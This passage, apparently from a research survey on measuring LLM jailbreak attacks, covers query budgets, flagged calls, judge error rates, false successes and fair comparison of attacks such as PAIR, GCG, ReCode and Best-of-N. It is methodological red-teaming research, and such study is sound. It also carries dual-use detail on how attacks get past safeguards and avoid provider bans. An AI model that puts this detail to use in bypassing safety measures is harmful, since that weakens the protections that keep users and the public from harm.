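Some earlier attacks avoided flagged queries with almost no limit on unflagged ones, and could make a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. In the example, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. Ignoring unflagged queries can therefore be as misleading as counting all queries equally.

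Flags can also change the ranking of attacks on language models. To compare attacks with different success rates, a tester can first divide each attack's average spend per behaviour by its success rate. *TRACE* (2026) defines the result as the expected cost per successful jailbreak, which includes what the attacker spent on failures.

He and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide the necessary data because the interface marked the calls that a filter had blocked. They tested their attack, ReCode, which rewrites a request, randomly alters some characters and embeds the result in code. They also tested a version without the random alterations.

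| | Full ReCode | Without random alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 100 behaviours | 46 | 38 |
| Target calls | 1,580 | 1,527 |
| Share of calls blocked | 40.4% | 29.3% |
| Calls per success | 34 | 40 |
| Blocked calls per success | 14 | 12 |

The full attack is cheaper if every call costs the same, but the simpler version becomes cheaper once a blocked call costs more than about four times as much as an ordinary one. Eight successes are too few to settle which version is better, though the example shows how the ranking can depend on c*.

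An attacker often can't tell which calls a provider has flagged or how many flags will lead to a ban, so any value of c* is partly a guess. If the interface marks flagged calls, testers can report both counts and let readers choose the weighting.

### One-off costs

Many attacks need preparation before they reach the first test behaviour. If the preparation costs F and each of n behaviours then costs v, the full cost per behaviour is

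F/n + v

A count of calls per behaviour usually gives only v.

Ready-made templates are the simplest example. He et al. found that one template from an attack called CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B with a single target call and no attacker model. Somebody had to write that template, and may have discarded many others first. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) allows at most ten target calls per behaviour, but its attack starts with a library of 16 prepared techniques. Training an attacker model, as IHO does, also requires one-off work.

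Tuning is easier to overlook. Pramanik and colleagues chose their attack's settings on 579 prompts and tested it on 196 others. This split guards against choosing settings that only suit the test prompts, but the figure of about two queries per success doesn't include the tuning on the first 579.

Preparation saves computation only if the attacker has enough behaviours to target. Zou and colleagues' search for a shared suffix used up to 12.8 million candidate evaluations, as many as 50 separate searches of 256,000. If the shared suffix works as well as individual ones, it saves computation for an attacker with more than 50 behaviours, while an attacker with only one would use 50 times as many evaluations as a separate search.

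Testers should therefore report F and n separately from v, and say who would incur F again. The next attacker can reuse a published template with almost no extra work, at least until providers block it, which Timm and colleagues expect for prompts that circulate widely. Settings tuned on one model may need retuning for the next, so anyone planning to attack a new model should count that work in full.

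## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

The number of queries per success is hard to interpret unless the tester defines success. A lenient judge raises an attack's success rate and can also make the attack appear to need fewer queries, because many attacks stop at the first reply the judge passes.

### The criterion and the judge

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate two things that jailbreak papers often treat as one. The criterion, s, is what the tester wants to know, such as whether an expert would find that a reply breaks the company's policy. The judge, J, is the imperfect stand-in that the experiment uses. If a share α of single attempts really succeed, the success rate that the judge reports is on average

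E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attempts that it marks as successful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successful.

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can both change with the target model. Suppose half of all attempts succeed on each of two models. On the first, the judge labels 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes. On the second, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but its labels give an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% on the first and 46% on the second. A tester who has measured the TPR and FPR can calculate the true success rate, α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 50% for both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and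 each attack.

Few papers state s clearly, and some test questions don't fit any reasonable version of it. One of Chu and colleagues' forbidden questions is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and many of their questions counted as successes even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless.

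### Four kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least compute searches the reply for refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled replies, general language models that follow written instructions, and people. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 replies.

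| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies passed | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal words | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

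The refusal-word rule wrongly counted 64% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks here, but only 23% in the PAIR paper. The difference probably comes from the sample. Of the 300 examples here, 100 were harmless but chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the rule counts an ordinary helpful answer as a success because it contains no refusal. If the rule made this mistake on all 100, its error rate on the other harmless replies was about 24%. A judge's error rate on one set of replies therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

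Refusal words also mislead in the other direction. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks with a word list and, separately, with two language models, counting a success only if both models classified the reply as harmful. One attack on Llama 3.2 succeeded on 83% of behaviours according to the word list and 18% according to the models. Another, on Qwen3, scored 39% with the list and 73% with the models. The list counts repetitive text and empty outlines as successes, and it counts harmful answers that mention legality or safety as failures. On Vicuna, a version of GCG beat the paper's own attack by 81% to 71% according to the list, but lost by 29% to 79% according to the models.

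Classifiers with public weights give repeatable results, but their accuracy varies with the text they classify. The HarmBench classifier matched human judgments on 78% of replies in the table above, and on 82% and 90% in two comparisons in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026).

A general language model can act as a judge without special training, but the wording of its instructions matters. Llama 3 70B often refused to act as a judge when Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues gave it the instructions from the PAIR paper. Boreiko and colleagues, who labelled 2,000 replies by hand, improved the same model's agreement with people by listing the kinds of harm it should consider.

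Human judgment is the usual standard, although even experts disagree on about one reply in twenty. Human labelling is also too expensive for attacks with large query budgets. In 2024, one team spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 replies, with five people reading each. At that price, labelling the replies to 10,000 Best-of-N attempts on a single behaviour would cost about $18,000.

### What StrongREJECT scores

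That team, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that estimates how much a reply would help somebody carry out the request. A language model reads the request and the reply and gives three scores. Refusal is 0 or 1. Specificity and convincingness run from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The final score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

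A refusal always scores 0. If a reply doesn't refuse and is rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 2 out of 5 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the reply scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. Anyone who wants a success rate must also choose the score at which a reply counts as a success.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores with the human labels, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusal-word matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and the judge from the PAIR paper 0.15 too high. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each about 0.01 too high. The choice of judge also changed which attacks looked best on GPT-3.5. StrongREJECT's ranking of the attacks correlated with the human ranking at 0.85, while the ranking by refusal words correlated at −0.39.

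StrongREJECT includes 313 questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that a judge can check the replies. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to reproduce the rubric's scores, for testers who want to run the judge on their own hardware.

### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply

HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), provides 510 behaviours, of which 110 include an image. Attackers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviours and must keep the other 410 for testing. HarmBench fixes the maximum length of the target's replies at 512 tokens, because Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge matched phrases.

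HarmBench also supplies its classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, and a separate check for copied text, used for the 100 copyright behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on replies that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many classifiers from earlier work did poorly on these cases.

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to test whether a defence refuses too much. It also publishes the prompts, replies, verdicts and query counts from each submitted attack, so other researchers can apply a better judge to old replies without rerunning the attack. The benchmark standardises the test but lets the attack's code vary, since a good attack may need to adapt to each defence.

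### Near-chance accuracy on flagged replies

Published estimates of how well judges work vary widely. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies, and three language models agreed with them 89% to 97% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues found that four judges did little better than chance.

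Schwinn and colleagues ran five methods, including unmodified requests, on four open models. They kept only replies that the StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5 and collected 6,642 human labels for them. People rated 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

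The filter explains much of the conflict with *GuidedBench*. It removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the replies that StrongREJECT had rated harmful, rightly or wrongly. The experiment therefore shows that other judges are poor at checking StrongREJECT's positive verdicts, but not that they get half of all replies wrong.

The 22% is more worrying, because an attack's success rate counts only positive verdicts. If harmful replies are rare, most of those verdicts can be false even when the judge's error rate is low. For example, if 50 of 10,000 replies are harmful, a judge that wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones as harmful reports 199 false successes and at most 50 real ones. The human labelers' standard for harm was not unusually strict, since they counted an inaccurate answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply.

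Newer systems have the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model judges tended to call safe replies unsafe. It left one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the judging.

### False successes accumulate

An attack usually succeeds on a behaviour if any of its attempts does, so every extra target call gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share ε of harmless replies and its errors are independent. An attack that never produces anything harmful will then have an apparent success rate after B calls of

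1 − (1 − ε)ᴮ

If a judge wrongly passes 2% of harmless replies (ε = 2%), the chance of at least one false success is 2% after one call, 18% after 10 and 87% after 100. To keep that chance below 5% after 100 calls, the judge could wrongly pass only about one harmless reply in 2,000. None of the six judges in the JailbreakBench comparison came close to that rate.

These errors favour attacks that make many calls. Suppose one attack really succeeds on 60% of behaviours within 10 calls and another on 30% within 100. If the same judge also recognises every real success, the measured success rates will be about 67% for the first attack and 91% for the second.

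False successes can also lower an attack's average number of calls, because an attack that stops at the first positive verdict may stop at a false one. It then loses the chance to find a real success later. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several positive verdicts per behaviour before stopping.

The judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request may also misclassify similar replies. In the extreme case, the judge passes every harmless reply on 2% of behaviours and none on the rest, so the apparent success rate stays at 2% however many calls the attack makes. In a milder case, the judge wrongly passes 4% of harmless replies on half of the behaviours and none on the other half. The average error rate is still 2%, but after 100 calls the apparent success rate is 49%, compared with 87% if the errors were independent.

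When a judge's errors are correlated within a behaviour, false positives accumulate more slowly, but repeated positive verdicts are also weaker evidence of success, because the judge may be making the same mistake on several similar replies.

Requiring two judges to agree helps less when their mistakes are correlated. If each judge independently counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, both will make that mistake on the same reply only 0.04% of the time, and 100 harmless replies will produce an apparent success rate of about 4%. If the judges make the same mistakes, requiring agreement doesn't help at all. Schwinn and colleagues found strong signs of shared mistakes. On some behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously but disagreed with people. On replies that the other three judges all got wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

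### Attacks that optimise against their judge

An attack can also exploit a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N does this only by chance, because it generates many replies and keeps one that passes. Other methods use the judge's score to decide what to try next, so they can learn to produce replies that the judge overrates. Schwinn and colleagues tested several attacks, including a variant of GCG that optimises a judge's score directly, and found that human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed.

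One safeguard is not to use the final judge during the search. Mazeika and colleagues recommend this after finding that several earlier papers evaluated attacks with the same measure the attacks had optimised. Li and colleagues' attack uses the crude word list to decide whether to continue and the two language models to make the final judgement.

The choice of final judge can change the measured gap between two attacks. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* evaluates IHO, which trains an attacker model on StrongREJECT scores. The paper also uses StrongREJECT for its main results, but repeats part of the comparison with the HarmBench classifier. Against circuit breakers, IHO led the untrained diffusion model by 72% to 25% with StrongREJECT but by only 60% to 50% with HarmBench. On ordinary Llama 3, IHO led by 80% to 50% with StrongREJECT, but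 the two tied at 88% with HarmBench.

Part of IHO's advantage may therefore be specific to the judge it trained on. But HarmBench may also have counted so many harmless replies as successes over 512 attempts that it hid a real difference. IHO still clearly led on two other defended models, by 53% to 33% and 53% to 28%, so the training probably improved the attack.

A stricter threshold is another remedy. The IHO team counts a reply as a success only if StrongREJECT scores it above 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, IHO's success rate against circuit breakers would have been 100%, and the untrained model's would have been 85%. The higher threshold probably removes many false successes, but it also rejects real answers that are vague or incomplete. Changing the threshold doesn't help if the judge's scores are unrelated to harm. When Schwinn and colleagues tested a judge called JailJudge on replies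 from Llama 3.1 8B, they found no threshold that separated harmful replies from harmless ones well.

### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct remedy is for people to read some of the replies that passed. In the IHO study, one author labelled replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8 as harmful or harmless. The author saw the original request and the reply, but not which attack or defence had produced them. The sample included up to 100 replies for each combination of attack and target, with at least one from every behaviour that had a reply scoring above 0.8.

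The largest gap in the study was for the untrained diffusion attack, the baseline for IHO, against circuit breakers. The success rate was 36.7% (22 of 60 behaviours) according to StrongREJECT but 11.7% (7 of 60) according to the human labels, so the automatic judge overstated success by 213%. The annotator read all 65 replies that had passed for this combination, so no sampling error affects the result.

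For the other combinations, the team estimated how many successes would survive a full reading. If p is the share of sampled positive verdicts that the annotator confirmed, and a behaviour has K positive verdicts, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The corrected success rate averages this value over all behaviours. With p = 0.5, a behaviour with one positive verdict counts as 0.5 of a success, and one with three counts as 0.875. After this correction, IHO's success rate was still well above that of the untrained attack, including on the commercial model GLM-5.3-Flash.

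The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it gives too much credit if one mistake accounts for several verdicts on the same behaviour. It also leaves out harmful replies that scored below 0.8. Hiding the attack's name reduced the risk of bias, but a second annotator would have shown how much the results depend on one person's reading.

Schwinn and colleagues also use a simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by p. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. But the correction is harsh on Best-of-N because it treats a behaviour with many positive verdicts the same as a behaviour with one.

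### Compliance and useful help

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. For example, a jailbreak that translates requests into Scots Gaelic had a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two tests of the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less capable. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model fine-tuned to undo its safety training. Dolphin would answer these requests anyway, so any fall in the quality of its answers had to come from the jailbreak. The second applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

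Most judges measure compliance. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the reply carries out the requested behaviour, and Schwinn and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether the content would work. StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring usefulness because it scores how specific and convincing a reply is, but such a reply can still be false. StrongREJECT's documentation describes a later version that also scores accuracy, which requires a correct answer for comparison.

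Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SceneJailEval* that accuracy matters for instructions about violent crime but not for hate speech, where writing the text is itself the harm. Maple and colleagues give separate scores for whether a reply legitimises a harm and whether it enables it.

Claims of query efficiency therefore usually give the number of calls needed to get a reply that looks compliant, and getting a useful answer can take more. JSB needed more calls when it had to reach a higher score before stopping, and even that score didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

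## Running the comparison under one budget

Small differences in how each attack is run can change which one appears best, even when the tester has settled the limits on the text, the unit for measuring the budget, and the judge. To prevent this, the tester should first state the claim, then fix the conditions, give every attack the same budget and tuning effort, log every call, and report success at every budget up to the maximum.

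### Stating the claim

An experiment can show whether, on a given version of Llama 3.1, attack A succeeds on more HarmBench behaviours than attack B when each has at most 20 target calls, but it cannot show that either attack is better in general. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the measured success rates in such a test are only estimates. The claim is about the estimands, which are the underlying success rates over all requests of that kind. Comparing two measured rates makes sense only if their estimands are comparable, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Two-year survival on a new drug, for example, is not comparable with three-year survival on the old one.

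Jailbreak papers do make comparisons of this sort. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model picks its tokens, had a published success rate of 89% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG. Its developers ran GCG for 500 iterations and generated one reply with the final suffix. For their own attack, they generated 392 replies, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one.

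The 31% is therefore a one-shot success rate, and the 89% is close to a best-of-392 rate. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply on each try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of getting at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing GCG on 392 of the 500 suffixes it passes through during its search. That would equalise the number of replies, though not the computation.

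One-shot success can't substitute for best-of-many success, even with the same attack and model. In an experiment on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 replies per request at each sampling setting. One-shot success stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but best-of-49 success rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a few per cent, which is enough for 49 tries to produce a success.

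Repeated tries also make the plain request a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study and sent each one to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 50 times, without any attack and at a high temperature. They got at least one success on 83% of the questions. Chu and colleagues had recorded 31% for the plain request with one try per question, and 88% with about 50 tries for LAA, the best attack in their tests on that model. The two teams used different judges, and many of the questions are barely harmful, but most of LAA's apparent advantage over the plain request may come from the extra tries.

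*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found something similar with JailbreakBench's requests. On Vicuna, the plain request succeeded in 33% of single tries and on 98% of behaviours within 80 tries. TAP, which could also make up to 80 calls, succeeded on 75%. Some of the 98% are probably false successes. Still, a paper that reports best-of-B success for a new attack should show that the attack beats sending the plain request B times.

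### Fixing the conditions

Every attack should face the same target, with the same version, filters, system prompt, chat template, reply length and temperature. Temperature affects which baselines make sense. He et al. set it to 0, which makes results easier to repeat. But resending the plain request then gains almost nothing, so their test can't show how much of an attack's success comes from repetition. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* uses a temperature of 1 to avoid this problem.

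The attacks also need the same access to the target. Some published code changes the system prompt as part of the attack, so *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* lets every attack control only the user's message, in a single turn. The behaviours and the final judge should be the same for every attack too.

The next step is to cap the number of calls each attack may make per behaviour. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* equalises this cap only within groups of similar attacks. Templates that set the style of the answer get five calls, templates that disguise the request get 36, and attacks that use an attacker model get 80. Readers can therefore compare attacks within a group but not across groups. For example, ReNeLLM's average of 76% with 80 calls is not comparable to the 50% achieved with five calls by a template that tells the model not to refuse.

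Capping only one resource lets an attack use any amount of the others. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) therefore compares its attack with earlier ones twice, once with equal numbers of attacker-model queries and once with equal numbers of tokens, where an output token counts as three input tokens. If an attack does better in both comparisons, its lead doesn't depend on which of the two units is capped.

Each attack should also get equal tuning effort. The tester can allow each attack the same number of trial settings and the same number of calls on a set of development behaviours, then freeze the settings before the test. Choosing settings on the test behaviours inflates the result even if every setting is equally good. With 100 behaviours and a true success rate of 50%, each measured rate has a standard deviation of five points, so the best of 20 settings would look about nine points too good on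 average if their errors were independent. The actual inflation would be smaller, because settings tested on the same behaviours tend to err in the same direction. Failing to tune the baseline is just as misleading. In *Claudini*, tuning alone brought plain GCG almost level with the best of 33 untuned methods.

### Logging every call

For every target call, the log should record the behaviour, the attack's settings and random seed, the call's position in the search, the prompt, the full reply, any filter action and the judge's verdict. It should also record the attacker-model and judge calls made since the previous target call. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail needed to recompute success on a different basis.

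If an attack runs several conversations in parallel, the tester has to decide in advance how to order their calls. With PAIR, the first ten calls include ten different openings if the tester sends every conversation's opening prompt first, but only four if the tester finishes each three-round conversation before starting the next. The two orders can produce different success rates at ten calls, even though the full runs contain the same prompts.

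The first ten calls of a 100-call run may understate what an attack can do with a budget of ten, because its user would have chosen different settings for so few calls. To support a claim about ten calls, the tester should run the attack with settings tuned for ten.

### Curves and the numbers that summarise them

Let bᵢ be the number of the target call at which an attack first succeeds on behaviour i, or infinity if it never does. Then

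ASR@B = the share of behaviours with bᵢ ≤ B

ATC_B = the average of min(bᵢ, B)

He et al. plot ASR@B for every B from 1 to 100. Unlike a single success rate, the curve shows how quickly an attack succeeds, where its success rate levels off and where it overtakes another attack's.

Average target calls (ATC) counts each failure as B calls, the full budget, whereas the average that Chao and colleagues report for PAIR leaves failures out. ATC should be reported with the success rate because attacks with different success rates can have the same ATC. With a budget of 20 calls, an attack that breaks half of the behaviours on the first call and never breaks the rest has an ATC of 10.5. An attack that breaks half of the behaviours on call 10 and the other half on call 11 has the same ATC, though it succeeds on all of them. For a fixed set of templates, He and colleagues report only the success rate,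 since the attack ends when the templates run out.

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against computation. For each cap λ on the number of steps, they record the share of behaviours broken, R(λ), and the average FLOPs used per behaviour, C(λ). The compute to reach risk τ is C(λ) at the smallest λ for which R(λ) is at least τ. With τ = 50%, this is the average compute per behaviour needed to break at least half of the test set, which a success rate alone doesn't show.

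The weakness of compute to 50% risk is that it treats all attacks that stay below 50% alike. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, PAIR reached 42% risk within ten steps and GCG reached 31%. Both are scored as infinite, the same as an attack that never succeeds.

Average efficiency summarises the whole curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation, C_max:

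AE = (1 / C_max) ∫ R dC

By this formula, AE is the average success rate over the range of computation, a unitless number between 0 and 1. But the paper's table gives AE as risk per TFLOP, so those values must come from a different calculation. AE also depends on where the tester ends the experiment. If an attack has levelled off at 60%, a longer run moves its AE closer to 60% even though the attack hasn't improved.

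Menon and Cheng proposed the step-discounted success rate in October 2026. It averages their discounted score over all behaviours, where a failure scores 0 and a success after K of the N extra calls allowed scores 1 − c (K / N)². This gives a single ranking in which late successes count for less than early ones.

That ranking can depend on c, which Menon and Cheng set to 0.2. No measured rate of detection or account bans supports that value. On Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of behaviours, and PAP, which rewrites the request once as a persuasive message, succeeded on 25%. The discount lowers PAIR's score to 24.8% and leaves PAP's at 25.0%, which puts PAP slightly ahead. PAIR would have stayed ahead with any c below about 0.19.

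The choice of N also affects the score, since a success after 20 extra calls loses 0.2 if N is 20 but only 0.05 if N is 40. The score also treats the attacks differently. It counts every round PAIR runs, but it counts GCG's iterations only up to the one with the lowest loss, which the attacker can identify only after finishing the search. Testers who use this score should publish the ASR@B curve with it and show the ranking for several values of c.

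### Success in n attempts from a longer log

Some attacks, such as Best-of-N, make attempts that don't depend on one another. The order of the attempts is then arbitrary, and the tester can use the whole log to estimate success at a smaller budget. If k of m logged attempts on a behaviour succeeded, the chance that n attempts drawn at random from the log include at least one success is

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

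Here C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n attempts from m, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. With 50 attempts, 5 successes and a budget of 10, the estimate is 0.69.

A simpler method treats the 5 successes in 50 as a fixed 10% chance and gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. This method's estimates are too low on average because errors in the measured chance don't cancel out. Suppose the true chance is 10% and a tester is equally likely to measure 5% or 15%. The simple method then gives 0.40 or 0.80, which average 0.60, not the correct 0.65. The formula with combinations has no such bias if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

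The tester should apply the formula to each behaviour separately and then average the results. If half of the behaviours have a 20% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the overall rate is 10%. Applying the formula to that overall rate predicts 65% success in ten attempts, but the correct figure is about 45%, because attacks on the second half never succeed.

The formula works only if the log continues after the first success and n is no larger than m. It doesn't suit PAIR or TAP, because their later prompts depend on earlier replies. For those attacks, the tester can repeat the whole search several times and count the share of runs that succeed within n calls.

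### Testing the difference

Suppose the first attack succeeds on 60 of 100 behaviours and the second on 52 of the same 100. The comparison should start from the individual behaviours:

| | Second attack succeeds | Second attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| First attack succeeds | 45 | 15 |
| First attack fails | 7 | 33 |

The 45 behaviours that both attacks broke and the 33 that neither broke don't help tell the attacks apart. If the attacks were equally good, each of the other 22 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7, in either direction, would then be about 0.13. The eight-point lead on 100 behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the first attack is better.

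An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.25, because it would ignore that both attacks faced the same easy and hard behaviours. With 200 behaviours and the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 14 and the paired p-value about 0.02.

He and colleagues use a bootstrap to get intervals for whole curves. They draw 2,000 new sets of requests from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recompute every attack's curve on each set. Because the attacks share the same requests in each set, a tester can also subtract one curve from another to get an interval for the gap, which is more informative than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

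The bootstrap covers uncertainty about the choice of requests but not random variation between runs. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeat every configuration with ten random seeds, which helps measure that variation. But a tester can't analyse ten runs on the same 100 behaviours as 1,000 independent results.

Comparing many attacks also makes false positives more likely. Eleven attacks make 55 pairs, and with a significance threshold of 0.05, about three pairs would seem to differ even if all the attacks were equally good. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance.

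### Baselines that don't get a fair chance

A new attack can beat an old one because the old one was reimplemented badly. *Jailbreak Foundry* measured how large such errors can be, using AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. One agent plans the implementation, one writes it and one checks it against the plan. The team reimplemented 30 attacks this way and matched each original paper's test settings as closely as possible. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above. A five-point lead over a reimplemented baseline is therefore no larger than a typical reimplementation error.

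The errors were biggest when the agents had only the paper. For five attacks, the team compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the official code. Average success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one complicated attack the difference was 48.6 percentage points. Much of the gain came from details such as default settings and output formats.

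A reimplementation can also be stronger than the original. The largest overshoot, from 68% to 88%, came partly from better handling of retries. An equal-budget test has to count every retry that reaches the target as a call. The team's average gap of +0.26 points is less reassuring than it looks, because they gave an extra round of repairs to attacks that fell more than ten points short of the published figure but not to attacks that overshot by as much.

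*Jailbreak Foundry* runs all 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge and the same set of requests. But it uses the settings from each attack's own paper, so its table doesn't compare the attacks under equal budgets.

Even a correct implementation can have unsuitable settings. PAIR works best with many short conversations. He and colleagues list a single limit of 100 iterations for it, with each prompt building on the previous reply, which suggests they ran one long conversation. If so, their results probably understate what PAIR can do with 100 calls. The attacker model also matters. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with a Mistral model of similar size, AutoDAN's average success on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.

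Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to reporting only one configuration of an attack. They ran PAIR on Mistral 7B with three sets of instructions for the attacker model and with one, two or three rounds, nine configurations in all. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of behaviours, but the average was 39.7%. They propose two further measures:

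Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Union Coverage = the share of behaviours that at least one configuration breaks

For PAIR on Mistral, the sensitivity measure is 0.425 and the union of the three sets of instructions succeeds on 88% of behaviours. Both figures mix the effect of the configuration with the effect of a larger budget. With three rounds each, the three sets succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of behaviours, which lowers the sensitivity measure to about 0.14. The union is allowed up to nine target calls per behaviour, three for each set, while the best single set is allowed only three. A fair comparison would give the best set nine calls too.

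The 16-point range at equal depth is still a serious problem for anyone using PAIR as a baseline. A new attack with 60% success would beat two of the three versions and lose to the third. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing results for all tested configurations, which usually takes little extra work because developers have already run them.

Different stopping rules can also spoil a comparison. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, for example, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers gave three attacks 500 iterations on each of 18 behaviours and used one final judge. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 15 behaviours. PAPILLON, a fuzzing attack that starts without human-written prompts, succeeded on four, and AttnGCG, a variant of GCG, succeeded on one.

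The three attacks had unequal numbers of chances to succeed. AttnGCG used its 500 iterations to build one suffix per behaviour, and the final judge evaluated one reply to it. GPTFuzzer made 500 target calls per behaviour, or 9,000 in total, and the final judge checked the replies that GPTFuzzer's own judge had passed, stopping once it confirmed one. PAPILLON stopped on each behaviour as soon as its own judge passed a reply, and the final judge evaluated only its best attempt.

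PAPILLON made 6,600 calls, so it used all 500 on at most 13 behaviours and stopped early on at least five. The final judge confirmed only four successes, so PAPILLON stopped early on at least one behaviour because of a reply that didn't count. GPTFuzzer's lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the lead comes from a better search.

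One remedy is to let every attack use its whole budget, then apply the final judge to all the logged replies. An attack that normally stops early can use its remaining calls to start a new search. Alternatively, each attack can submit one reply per behaviour for final judging, which also keeps false successes from accumulating. Either rule is fair if it applies to every attack.

### Reporting checklist

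1. The claim, the target's exact version and settings, the attacker's access and the limits on the text.
2. The behaviours used for tuning and those used for testing.
3. The final judge and its error rates for each attack and target.
4. The budget per behaviour, what counts as a call, and the stopping rule.
5. Each attack's code, attacker model and settings, the effort spent on tuning it, and how closely the code reproduces the published result.
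6. ASR@B curves with intervals for every attack and for the plain request, with ATC or compute to a given risk as a summary.
7. The number of behaviours that only one of the two attacks broke, with a paired test.
8. Attacker-model calls, tokens or FLOPs, and one-off preparation costs, each as a separate figure.
9. The full log or, if the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the verdict on every call.

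## Estimating success at budgets not tested

A log of 100 attempts per behaviour gives direct estimates of success for budgets up to 100 attempts. To estimate success at 1,000 or 10,000 attempts, a tester needs a model of how the chance of success varies between behaviours. Most such models assume attempts are independent, as they are in Best-of-N.

### Why the average rises slowly

If each attempt on a behaviour succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. If p were 0.1 for every behaviour, 100 attempts would all fail on only about 0.003% of behaviours.

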